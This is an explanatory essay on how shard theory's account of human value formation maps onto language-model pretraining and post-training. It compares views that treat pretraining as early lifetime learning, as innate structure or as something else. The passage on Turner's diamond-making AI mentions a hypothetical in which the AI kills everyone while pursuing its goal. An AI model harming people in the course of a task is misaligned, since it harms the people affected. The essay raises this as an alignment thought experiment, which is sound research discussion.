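# Language model pretraining and shard theory's account of human development

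## How shard theory says human values form, and how language models are trained

Shard theory is an account of how human values form. On this account, the genome builds simple circuits that issue reward when they detect things such as sugar, but it does not write values into the brain. Over a lifetime, that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, until some of them become lasting influences on what a person decides. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the idea in early 2022. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) then presented it to other researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, in *Shard Theory*, a sequence of essays on the internet forum LessWrong. Pope and Turner wrote the central essay, *The shard theory of human values*.

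Their interest in people was partly practical. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, Pope argued that the best way to give an AI human-like values is to reproduce, as far as possible, the process that produced them in humans. He compared this to copying a painting by painting it again. A photograph matches the colours more exactly, but a painted copy may also match properties nobody thought to measure, such as the brushwork or the smell of the paint. A related hope, which might be called shard-theoretic optimism, is that if crude reward reliably produces decent values in people, simple and imperfect feedback might do the same in an AI.

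The plan requires knowing which part of an AI's training corresponds to which part of a human life. This is unclear for language models, which first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and only afterwards receive feedback on their behavior.

### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner start by assuming that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles perception, language and planning, is initially random at the local level. The genome may determine which regions connect to which, but it does not determine the fine wiring inside a region, where a person's knowledge will be stored.

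They rely here on Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, whose essay *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026) defines the idea. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Byrnes thinks this is true of more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume: the cortex and striatum, which make up about 80 per cent, and the cerebellum, which adds about 10. His exceptions are the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he says are active and useful from birth. He compares the parts that learn from scratch to a neural network that starts with random weights. The network's architecture may be elaborate and may make some patterns easier to learn than others, but the network still has to learn them.

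This is a hypothesis, and the evidence on newborns is hard to interpret. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains that control slowly over the first year and beyond. But he also points to the decades-long dispute over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Newborns may stick out their tongues at anything striking, such as flashing lights or bursts of music. And a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Byrnes is not sure whether his view is mainstream in neuroscience, though Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes it favorably.

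Under shard theory, the learning rules, the wiring plan and the speed at which different brain regions learn can all be innate, so the infant is not a blank slate. Pope lists some behaviours as hard-wired, including the heartbeat, a tendency of the eyes to follow faces, and probably the flinch from pain. He also accepts that the genome specifies some brain regions much more tightly than others, with the prefrontal cortex among the least tightly specified.

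The next assumption is that the brain learns by self-supervised prediction. It predicts its next input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and corrects the error, without needing rewards or labelled answers. Pope and Turner mean predictions at every level, from whether a cell in the visual cortex will detect an edge to whether a person is about to recognise a friend. In the interview, Pope adds that the brain also predicts the state of the body, and that its predictions range from what the person will see in the next second to whether they will soon fall ill.

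Finally, they assume that the brain learns by reinforcement. Hard-coded circuits issue reward, which strengthens the computations that led to it, so that they fire more readily in similar situations later. Each time this happens is called a reinforcement event. The mechanism that decides which computations get the credit is probably crude, at least at first. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, suggests that it could strengthen everything that ran in the last thirty seconds, except whatever was already running just before that. Such a rule would also strengthen stray twitches, but twitches don't reliably come before a reward such as sugar, so repetition doesn't build them up much.

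Reward can also acquire new triggers. If a dog trainer always makes the same sound before giving a treat, the sound itself becomes rewarding. Pope includes these learned reinforcers in the account.

### What the genome can reach

If fine wiring is random at birth, the genome faces a problem that Turner described in his own companion essay. Suppose an engineer wants to build an AI that cares about trees. The trained network will contain some concept of a tree, but the engineer can't know before training which circuits will hold it, so they can't write a program in advance to find the concept and attach a motive to it.

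The same limit applies to the concept of death. A child forms this concept somewhere in the cortex, at a place the genome does not fix, so the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and then makes her afraid. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, of cheating on a partner, or of someone's higher status. If this argument from information inaccessibility is right, people's fear of death and love of their families must arise indirectly, from simpler machinery.

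The genome does fix the locations of sensory inputs, such as the nerve cells that carry signals from the retina. A crude detector for cute faces could connect to those cells and trigger reward, and a detector for sugar could connect to the tongue.

The argument would not hold if every brain formed its concept of a person in the same relative location, because a hard-wired circuit could then check that location. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so such a circuit would miss the concept in their brains, and they would lose any concern for others that depended on it. He infers that no such circuit plays an important role. At various times in 2022, he put the chance that the genome does access several interesting mental events, by any means, at 4, 8 and 3 per cent.

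That looks too confident, and the claim also has to be reconciled with twin studies that find many human preferences partly heritable. An experiment that Pope recounted a year later shows one way around the barrier. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although it had only ever given them an unpleasant taste. Pope's explanation, which follows Byrnes, is that the genome hard-wires a predictor for the taste of salt. Over the rat's life, the predictor learns which things in the world come before that taste, and a hard-coded rule makes those things attractive when the body lacks salt. The genome can thus use a fixed sensory input to influence how the rat responds to a learned concept. This is fairly easy for salt,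 which has a taste, but it is much less clear what sensory input could play the same role for death.

### How a baby comes to model the world

According to Pope and Turner, learning from prediction builds the world model, which is the learned representation of how things are and what will happen next, while learning from reward builds values.

An appendix to their essay, also speculative, sketches how the world model might grow. A newborn makes one prediction error after another. The easiest way to reduce these errors is to predict that nothing will change from moment to moment, which is often nearly right for a baby lying still. Meanwhile, her visual cortex learns to detect edges, because edges appear regularly in what she sees. Next she learns to register when her head or eyes are moving, since movement shifts the whole visual scene in a predictable way. Other predictions can reuse the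 circuit that registers movement, and this reuse favours general-purpose circuits over specialised ones.

She then learns to predict from a motor command where her arm will shortly be, which Pope and Turner see as the beginning of a model of herself. Next she learns that a square thing that has been drifting left will probably drift further left, and that a thing that vanished when she turned her head will reappear when she turns back. To predict that reappearance, she needs short-term memory and some summary of the absent object. Over time such rules merge into a general expectation that objects persist out of sight. Pope and Turner note that crows reach the stages of object permanence in an order similar to that of human infants, which they take as weak evidence that prediction pushes learners along a common path.

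Reward plays a small part even here. For instance, a crude innate face detector might trigger reward and so draw the infant's attention towards people, which leads her to learn more about them.

Most human values are about things in the world, such as friends, food or fairness, so they need some representation of the world to attach to. Pope and Turner therefore infer that babies have no recognisable values until they have a proto-world-model, a rough first version of the world model. They deduce this from their assumptions and did not observe it in infants, so the inference is only as strong as the claim that the cortex learns from scratch.

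### From a taste of sugar to a shard

The essay's best-known example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. Suppose that the genome builds a circuit that issues reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. If she happens to pick up the pouch and sip, the reward strengthens the computations that moved her hand, making her somewhat more likely to reach for a pouch the next time one is in front of her.

At this point she has only a reflex that moves her arm towards a pouch when one appears in the middle of her visual field. She cannot behave differently when there is juice behind her, because she has no representation of what is behind her.

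Learning to predict eventually gives her a world model, which can contain a pouch that she cannot see. One day, with juice behind her, she happens to turn around and see the pouch. Her old reflex makes her reach for it, and she drinks. The reward strengthens both the reach and the turn, and it strengthens the turn specifically for situations in which she models the juice as being behind her. After many such episodes, a group of habits has become tied to the concept of juice.

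Planning can develop in the same way. Her brain has already learned by prediction what her movements lead to, so a rule such as "if this movement will bring a juice pouch into view, make it" needs little extra machinery. Reward strengthens the rule whenever it works. Once she has rules like this, she can combine several steps to fetch juice from across the room.

Together, these influences make up the juice-shard. A shard is a set of influences on decisions that similar past reinforcement events built up and that are active in particular contexts. The baby will have other shards, perhaps including one that draws her to friendly adults. Pope and Turner describe conflicting shards as bidding for and against plans, but they don't give a procedure for finding a shard in a brain or a rule for how the bids combine.

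The shard forms around juice rather than reward because reward strengthened the computations that got the baby her drink, and those involved the concept of a juice pouch. None of them involved the thought "this will set off my sugar circuit", so no influence of that kind grew. A strong juice-shard therefore gives an adult no reason to want an electrode on her reward circuit. Her world model predicts that she would drink less juice afterwards, so the shard makes her less inclined to choose it. This argument depends on the baby having no concept of her own reward circuitry when her habits form, and it leaves open what would happen in a learner that had one.

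In shard theory, a value is any contextual influence on decision-making, from caring for a friend to wanting a donut. Ordinary usage is much narrower and tends to reserve the word for things a person would stand by on reflection. In the interview, Pope drew a further distinction that matters for language models. People's values show both in how they rank plans and in which plans occur to them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of a fire crew carrying her out, and it doesn't occur to them that an explosion would also get her out. If some of a person's values lie in what she naturally imagines, the division of labour is less clear-cut than the 2022 essay presents it, because what comes naturally to mind depends heavily on the predictive model.

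### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights at random, and the untrained network produces gibberish. At this stage it closely resembles the newborn cortex as Byrnes describes it, which is unsurprising because he took the comparison from machine learning.

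Then comes pretraining. The developers collect an enormous body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the weights so that the network assigns a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the quantity that this training pushes up:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

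Here θ stands for the weights, x for a text of T tokens drawn from the collection D, and P for the probability that the network gives to each token given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for whether the text is true, kind or useful. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, describes as "knowledge without behavior". Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

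Post-training is everything after pretraining that shapes the model's behaviour. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model prompts together with good responses. The formula is almost the same, except that the sum now runs only over the tokens of the response, given the prompt. Fine-tuning is therefore still prediction, on a small and carefully chosen set of texts, and it uses no reward.

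*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard version of preference training. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

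Many recent systems also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the result, and success earns reward. Some developers use these rewards in place of human preferences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers did not need a reward model, whose errors might swamp the signal, because every training prompt allowed an automatic check. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. The book also notes that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. The same limit applies in the juice story, where sugar cannot teach the baby anything until she has got the juice into her mouth.

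The order of the stages varies. Among the open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before the preference stage. One variant of OLMo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning on the base model, without fine-tuning it first.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full record of a training run. The team first trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens. They followed this with a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens per run, with extra mathematics and code, and then a stage on long documents. These stages took about 47 days in total. Post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. Pretraining and post-training also overlap somewhat, because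 the team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training.

In 2023 Pope described both brains and language models as mostly prediction with "a little bit of RL on top". The Olmo figures still roughly fit that description, at least when measured in hours. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, so RL may not remain a small part of training.

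### One learner at once, or two stages in turn

The baby in the juice story learns from prediction and reward during the same hours, and each kind of learning affects the other. Her growing model of the room gives reward new things to strengthen, and the habits that reward strengthens change what she sees next and so what she learns to predict. A language model, by contrast, is trained on trillions of tokens before it receives any reward. By then it has concepts of death, friendship and juice, all learned from the writing of people who already had values. Pope noted this mismatch, remarking that a reward system that switched on only after childhood would be absurd in a biological organism.

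So the theory alone does not settle what pretraining corresponds to in human development. A mapping, as used here, is a claim that a stage of model training plays the role of a particular part of human development. There are four mappings to consider.

- **Early lifetime learning:** pretraining does for the model what sensory prediction does for an infant, and post-training stands in for the reward that shapes her values.
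- **Innate structure:** pretraining does the work that evolution did for people, so that the model's "lifetime" begins only with post-training.
- **Cultural inheritance:** pretraining hands the model the accumulated knowledge and norms of other people, a kind of learning that the 2022 essay leaves out.
- **No single counterpart:** pretraining combines jobs that different processes do in human development, or does them in a way that no human process matches, so any comparison has to go one job at a time.

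## The view that pretraining is early lifetime learning

Pope is the main proponent of the view that pretraining does for a language model what early experience does for a child. In his June 2023 interview with AXRP, he compared pretraining to the brain's prediction of sensory input, calling it "learning to predict a sensory environment" that happens to consist of text. In both cases, a smaller amount of reinforcement learning then directs what the system has learned through prediction. He didn't think text made language models a special case, since the same method extends easily to images and sound.

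### How the parts line up

Set side by side, and filled in where Pope left a pairing implicit, the comparison looks like this:

| Human development | Language model training |
|---|---|
| The genome's wiring plan and learning rules | Architecture and initial weights |
| The brain's built-in objective: prediction error and reward | The loss function and the feedback signal |
| An infant's sensory experience | The pretraining text |
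| The child's world model | What the base model has learned |
| Reward circuitry | Human raters, reward models and automatic checks |
| Shards | Tendencies that post-training strengthens |

The genome is the most important entry in the table. Pope says the genome's plan for the cortex contains little information about behaviour and amounts to an initialisation, a network's starting state. On this view, the genome resembles the code developers write before training, and pretraining corresponds to part of the lifetime that follows.

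Some parts of human development have no counterpart in the table. An infant's eyes tend to turn towards faces, which changes what she sees and so what she learns. Pope doesn't attribute this tendency to either the reward system or the predictive objective. The nearest equivalent might be a developer's choice of which texts to include in the training data. People can also silently rethink their moral philosophy and end up with different values. A model's weights change only when developers run an update, on inputs and outputs they can inspect. Pope accepts this difference and thinks the model's way of changing is safer.

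Pope's most direct evidence for the comparison comes from brain recordings. Researchers record activity in people's language areas as they read or hear a text, run a language model on the same text, and fit a linear function to predict the recordings from the model's internal activations. Trained models predict the recordings much better than untrained ones, he says, and in some studies they do as well as the noise in the recordings allows. He also recalled a study in which the match improved when the model learned to predict several tokens ahead rather than one.

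These results make it more plausible that brains and language models process text in similar ways. But they compare trained models with the brains of people who can already read. Those people have had years of learning from both prediction and reward, so the match can't show that pretraining resembles infancy in particular.

### Why a lifetime and not evolution

Before Pope wrote about this, people worried about AI often compared training to evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of a person's genes that survive through them and their relatives, yet people care about many other things. An AI might likewise end up with goals very different from the one its developers trained it on.

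Pope replied in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that evolution never acted on human values directly. It selected genomes, which set up a learning process and its reward circuitry, and that process shaped each person's values. If we already know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings, knowing about evolution adds nothing to our understanding of her values. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights of the network that does the thinking, as learning directly changes a brain. Pope adds that the genome has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a large network, and that experience with scaling suggests the number of parts strongly affects how a system learns.

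He quantified the contrast a year later in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. Evolution then takes one step, and whatever the brain learned but did not pass on is lost at death, a process that no developer uses to train AI systems.

Pope's remaining reasons mostly concern the quality of the evidence. Humans evolved only once, long ago, in conditions nobody can reconstruct in detail. Billions of people with varied brains and upbringings are forming values now, and researchers can observe them. Evolution also could not have made people value genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. Turner, whom Pope quotes, points out that reward can only strengthen thoughts a person has. People can come to value lollipops or other people because they learn those concepts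 early through prediction.

Pope reaches the fairly hopeful conclusion that people's values have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding, so someone who grew up fond of dogs probably doesn't want a future without them. In 2022 he gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in his thinking about how training shapes an AI's values, evolution 4 per cent, and everything else, including machine learning experiments, 36 per cent. He later added a note that his weights had shifted "quite a lot" towards machine learning results, and by 2023 he described human learning as not especially informative, though still much more so than evolution.

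Pope argues convincingly that gradient descent, unlike natural selection, adjusts one learner step by step. His argument settles less about pretraining, because he compares a human lifetime to the whole training of an AI, including a reward function, and pretraining has no reward function. Someone could accept everything he says about gradient descent and still think that pretraining plays the role of innate structure, because it ends before the model receives any feedback.

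### Turner's plan for a diamond-making AI

Turner assigned a self-supervised stage its place in a training plan of his own. In 2022 he took up a simplified alignment problem, which is to train an AI that makes lots of diamonds. Diamonds are a much simpler target than human values, but the problem still tests whether training can instil a chosen goal. (In Turner's story the AI kills everyone along the way, and the plan still counts as a success.) He proposed three steps:

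1. Train a very large network by self-supervised learning on several kinds of data, with more about diamonds than usual, so that it acquires the concepts it needs to understand the world.
2. Give the network a memory and a way to act, and train it to imitate people in simulations before moving it to a robot. Some of these people walk towards diamonds because they want them.
3. Reward the AI for getting near diamonds, on tasks that range from walking up to one to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes. Self-supervised learning continues throughout.

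The diamond-shard begins to form in the third step. Because the network already has a concept of diamonds, Turner expects a fairly simple change to its weights to produce a rule such as "if there is a diamond, approach it". To prevent a cruder rule, such as approaching anything shiny, the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, a white shiny object or five chairs and penalise the AI if it approaches. Few concepts other than "diamond" then distinguish the rewarded cases from the penalised ones.

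This follows the juice story, but with the learning divided into stages. The AI learns the concept through prediction and then comes to want the thing through reward, as Pope's mapping requires. Turner guessed that shard theory would describe such an AI, but he noted that it would not share the brain's built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, and he left the question to experiment.

However, language models go through something very like the imitation step during pretraining, and that step has no counterpart in the story of the baby and her juice. Text describes the world, but it also records what people do when they write. A network that learns to predict the next word learns to write as they would. Pretraining therefore combines Turner's first two steps, and the model has already learned many human behaviours when it first receives reward.

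### Which human values could come from prediction

How much this matters depends on what counts as a value. Pope distinguishes a person's generative prior, which is her tendency to think of some plans before others, from her discriminative preferences, which are how she ranks those plans. To illustrate the prior, he imagines researchers who penalise groups of beetles for breeding too fast. When people are asked what will evolve, they tend to think first of beetles that restrain their breeding. This is a poor prediction by the standards of evolutionary biology, but it is how a considerate person might hope the beetles would respond.

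Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for AXRP, objected that many ideas come to mind only because they are familiar or easy, which has little to do with values in the sense that matters for alignment. Pope partly agreed. He thought values differ from other mental habits mainly because the person and the people around her endorse them. For example, a programmer wants to remain a good person, but wouldn't much mind if a pill made her better at JavaScript than at Python.

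Pretraining could plausibly supply the generative prior, since a base model is a prior over text. It will tend to describe the kinds of rescue that people write about when asked for a way to get someone out of a burning building.

Discriminative preferences are harder to get from prediction. A base model ranks possible continuations by how likely they are, so a cliché can rank above a wise remark. Still, it learns many of the distinctions needed to judge plans. Pope describes work in which researchers attached a classifier for positive and negative sentiment to a GPT model's internal activations, then used it to make the model's writing more positive. The classifier needed only 200 labelled examples, presumably because pretraining had already taught the model most of the difference. Pope warns that such classifiers are fragile, and that the text with the highest possible score would probably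 be nonsense.

His account of reinforcement learning connects the two kinds of value. In theory, he says, fine-tuning a model with reward is equivalent to sampling from the pretrained model on the condition that the output earns high reward. Bayes' rule turns this into a formula:

$$P(x \mid \text{high reward}) \propto P(x)\, P(\text{high reward} \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is the pretrained model's generative prior, the probability it gives to an output x. The other factor is the chance that x earns high reward, which plays the role of discriminative preferences. Real training only approximates this. But if the approximation is good, feedback selects among outputs the model might already have written, and where feedback doesn't favor one output over another, the prior determines which is more likely. Pretraining then contributes more to a model's values than prediction contributes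 to the baby's, because before her first sip of juice the baby had no plans about juice that reward could reinforce.

### Learning from other people's actions

An infant learns partly by moving, and she later uses what she learned from her movements to plan. A base model takes no actions during pretraining. Its developers fix the text in advance, so its predictions don't change what it reads next. It learns what tends to follow from other people's actions, but only from what those people chose to write down.

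Turner saw the same limitation in his own plan. He did not expect the AI to start modelling itself during the self-supervised and imitation steps, because its computations there did not affect the data it received later.

Pope would reply that the kind of data matters less than one might think. Filan asked him whether brains and language models should turn out quite different, since Pope had argued that what a network learns depends heavily on its training data and had admitted that nobody teaches children by having them predict academic papers. Pope conceded that some parts would differ, but listed things that carry over when the data changes. GPT-3 could learn to classify images from a few examples when researchers converted the images into text tokens. Models trained only on text and models trained only on images represent some things in similar ways. Blind people have much the same moral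 values as sighted people, although they lack a major source of data and evolution probably did nothing to prepare for their case. Pope made a similar point about people who have lived with half a brain since shortly after birth.

Blindness is good evidence that human values don't depend on any particular sense, but weak evidence about base models. A blind child still reaches for things, crawls into furniture, gets hugs and feels the results of her own movements. To support the mapping fully, Pope would need an example of a person who had only ever watched or listened.

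Turner's plan suggests a better answer: keep training the AI on prediction after it begins to act. If it opens a door, it can predict what it will see next only by taking its own action into account, so this training would encourage it to develop a model of itself. Pretraining would then correspond to the part of infancy that a child spends observing, and the later training would correspond to the rest. The later training might be quick, because a model that has read a lot about opening doors mostly needs to learn that it is now the one opening them. This answer fits Turner's design better than it fits the standard recipe for language models, in which training on reward largely replaces training on prediction.

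### Values before any reward

The other mismatch is more serious because it concerns where values come from. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then working, gives the example of someone whose friend smiles at her joke. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke and so helps to build a lasting influence towards friendship, which would not form without the reward.

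A base model has no history of reward, yet given the opening lines of an affectionate letter to an old friend, it is likely to continue the letter affectionately. Shard theory defines a value as any contextual influence on decisions, so if choosing the next word counts as a decision, the opening of the letter activates a value. This value is not a shard, because a shard must also have grown out of reinforcement. The two definitions coincide in the baby but not in the base model. Pope seems comfortable with the broader one. He told AXRP that GPT models arguably have broader values than people do, since they can act on whatever values fit the prompt.

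A defender of the mapping could say that a base model has only learned about people's values without acquiring them, just as a child can predict that her brother wants the last biscuit without wanting him to have it. But the child's own motives affect how she acts on her prediction. In a base model, the estimated probability that an affectionate person would write a certain word is also the probability that the model writes it, so what it has learned about other people's values directly controls its behaviour.

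The defender can answer that this control depends on the prompt. Given a different opening, the same model will write a cruel letter, and there may be nothing to draw it back towards kindness. People's shards do more than respond to the current situation. Filan gave Pope the example of people who don't want an Oreo near them because they would then want to eat it. Pope explained that the shards active in more abstract thinking arrange a person's surroundings so that a competing shard stays inactive. If base models show no comparable tendency to hold on to some values across prompts, the distinction between knowing about values and having them holds, and so does the mapping. Experiments on base models can test whether they have this tendency.

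Alternatively, the defender could accept that prediction produces some values without reward, in people as well as in models. This would keep the mapping but change shard theory, at least for the values involved in generating plans. Pope has not ruled this out. He said that shards can act both when a person generates plans and when she judges them, but declined to say whether the same shards do both, because he saw no evidence either way.

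Pope's beetle example, however, suggests that the generative prior has different origins in people and in models. People who imagine noble beetles are making a bad prediction, which Pope attributes to the influence of their values. A base model that writes about noble beetles may be predicting well, because its task is to predict what people write, and people write about noble beetles. Any reward that helped to produce the bias acted on those writers, before the model's training began.

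## The view that pretraining supplies innate structure

A base model can write a letter, plan a rescue and explain what juice is before it receives any reward. In this respect it is more like an animal that can do a great deal at birth than like Pope's infant. On the innate-structure view, pretraining plays the role of evolution, and the model's "lifetime" begins with post-training.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called pretraining "our crappy evolution" in *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025). He points out that a zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. He infers that its DNA encodes a powerful starting state for its brain. Language models start from random weights, and nobody can rerun evolution to find better ones. But developers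 have a huge supply of internet documents, and training a network to predict them gets it to the point where reinforcement learning can begin.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy recalled trying to build an agent at OpenAI that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It mostly pressed keys and clicked at random, so it almost never earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. Karpathy calls this the cold start problem. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which already have useful representations, and the agents are far more competent.

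Karpathy claims that the two processes do the same job, which is to provide a starting point for reinforcement. He doesn't claim that they are otherwise alike. He thinks animals hardly ever learn the way models do in pretraining, by having someone dictate their actions, and he describes language models as "ghosts" that imitate human documents.

Karpathy also made two claims about animals that conflict more directly with shard theory. He said that much of what looks like learning is really the brain maturing, and that people use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills and hardly at all for problem-solving. He gave little evidence for the second claim. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, but his only argument is that he predicts people, including himself, better when he assumes the opposite.

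A newborn zebra's ability to run is weak evidence about human values. Human newborns can't run, and the zebra's running might depend largely on the brainstem, which Byrnes excludes from the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. The example shows that evolution can build complex skills, but not that a newborn's cortex contains knowledge.

### Training as evolution

The linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro take the comparison further in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), where they argue that language model training is a form of evolution and that "learning" is the wrong word for it.

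Researchers disagree about whether children need innate knowledge to learn grammar. Dutch speakers shorten *dat is goed* ("that is good") to *das goed*, but they don't shorten *dat is* in *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). Nobody teaches children this. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out such rules, so they must have an innate universal grammar that narrows the possibilities. Some researchers reply that language models master grammar without one, which suggests that children could too.

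Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro think this reply confuses evolution with learning. They compare the possible settings of a network's weights to a population of organisms, each update to a small mutation, and the training text to an environment in which a setting that predicts the text badly "dies". They also cite ChatGPT's estimate that a person reading without a break would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text, a span they consider closer to the timescale of evolution than to that of a childhood.

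The analogy with evolution does not hold for selection. Mutations are blind, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error. Training also updates a single network, which keeps what it has learned from one update to the next, rather than a population that reproduces. The linguists call the network's architecture a "digital genome" because it limits what the network can learn without determining what it will learn. Pope makes the same comparison, and it undercuts the linguists' argument, because if the network has its genome before training starts, then training takes place within one organism's lifetime.

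Their essay makes a useful prediction. If pretraining gives a model something like universal grammar, the model should learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little data but struggle, as people would, with an invented language that breaks the rules of universal grammar. A positive result would show that pretraining can give a model a bias that guides later learning, which is much of what people mean by innate structure, but it would show this only for grammar. On values, the linguists say only that language models have no real goals, which they think is why a model can be helpful in one context and unhelpful in another.

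### What evolution could pass on

Byrnes rejects the comparison between evolution and pretraining. In an exchange on LessWrong, he wrote that evolution is much more like a search over network architectures, reward functions and hyperparameters (settings such as the speed of learning). Developers do something similar when they try many designs and keep the ones that train well.

Byrnes's correspondent suggested that evolution in effect pretrains the cortex, because it fixes the folds and main connections and so greatly restricts what each region can learn. Byrnes replied that a convolutional network, whose wiring makes it look for the same patterns in every part of an image, learns different things than a fully connected network trained on the same data, but nobody would call a convolutional network with random weights pretrained. His correspondent conceded that evolution doesn't supply working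 synaptic weights and that "pretraining" was the wrong word.

Byrnes also doubts that innate circuits contain knowledge in the ordinary sense. The brainstem triggers vomiting when it receives certain signals, but he wouldn't say it knows when to vomit, just as he wouldn't say a thermostat knows when to turn on the heating. Someone who had never vomited, or seen or heard of it, would have the reflex without knowing that vomiting exists.

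Patel raised a similar objection with Karpathy. He argued that evolution has to pass everything through about three gigabytes of DNA, which can't specify every synapse, so evolution must have found something closer to an algorithm for acquiring knowledge than to knowledge itself, whereas pretraining stores knowledge in the weights. Karpathy agreed that DNA must involve "miraculous compression" and that it encodes learning algorithms that take over during life.

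The size of the genome doesn't settle the matter. DNA has four letters, so each of the genome's three billion letters needs only two bits. That comes to about 0.75 gigabytes, enough to hold a small language model with 300 million weights. How much of an adult brain the genome could determine matters more. In a 2022 debate about shard theory, one participant put the capacity of the synapses in the cortex and cerebellum at about 10¹⁵ bits, against about 10⁹ for the genome. Another objected that a short program can produce a very long output. That is true, and it may be how a zebra's genome enables it to control its legs. But a short program can't produce a long list of arbitrary facts, and a base model has learned a great many such facts.

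Karpathy's fuller answer was that pretraining does two separate things. It fills the network with knowledge, and it also builds circuits for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt without any change to the weights. He would like to remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects holds models back, and keep the "cognitive core". Patel had suggested something similar, namely that pretraining resembles evolution to the extent that it produces a better learner. (Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, places pretraining between evolution and lifetime learning.)

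This makes the analogy more plausible, but it also changes what counts as the model's lifetime. If pretraining resembles evolution because it builds something that can learn from a prompt, then the closest thing to a lifetime is a single conversation. Patel drew this parallel himself, and estimated that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights retains about 0.07 bits for each token of its pretraining text but stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its prompt, or 35 million times as much. However, no reward changes the weights during a conversation, so it contains no reinforcement events in shard theory's sense. Post-training does include such events, but in this version of the analogy it would be a further round of evolution.

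### A newborn with human concepts

This mapping is the hardest of the four to reconcile with shard theory. Pope and Turner's account of values depends on the assumption that a newborn's cortex is random at the local level. The baby's juice-shard starts as a reflex and grows more sophisticated as her world model does. On the innate-structure mapping, a model already has concepts of juice, friendship and death at "birth", and it can already write as someone who cares about them would. The slow growth from reflex to plan therefore has no counterpart. The genome's problem of information inaccessibility has no counterpart either, because the concepts exist before developers give any feedback.

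If human newborns start life with as much structure as a base model has after pretraining, shard theory is wrong about people. If they start with less, the theory may be right about people, but a base model begins post-training, its "lifetime" under this mapping, in a condition no child has ever been in, so what we know about children would be a poor guide to what post-training does.

The theory's scope is also a problem. In another LessWrong discussion, someone argued that evolution supports shard theory, because survival, exploration and cooperation helped our ancestors to reproduce and mammals came to value such things for their own sake. A commenter who was apparently one of the theory's developers replied that shard theory makes no predictions about "the evolutionary regime", except insofar as evolution produces creatures that learn mostly from scratch through something like prediction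 and reinforcement. The commenter added that early versions of the theory had mistakenly focused on selection among neural circuits.

The first person replied that genes which promote useful values would spread even if every individual learns from scratch. That is probably right, but it explains why people have the reward circuitry they do, while shard theory is about how that circuitry shapes a learner. If pretraining is a kind of evolution, shard theory doesn't explain where a base model's tendencies come from and could apply only to what post-training adds.

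### How innate are human values?

Shard theory might be wrong about newborns. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in October 2022 that the theory underestimates how much of human values is innate. If he is right, the poor fit between shard theory and the comparison of pretraining to innate structure is more a problem for the theory than for the comparison.

Miller's evidence comes from behaviour genetics. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation within a given population that genetic differences account for. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, with an average heritability of 0.49. Political values have a heritability of about 0.4, and researchers have found that moral and religious values are heritable too. Growing up in the same family usually makes surprisingly little difference.

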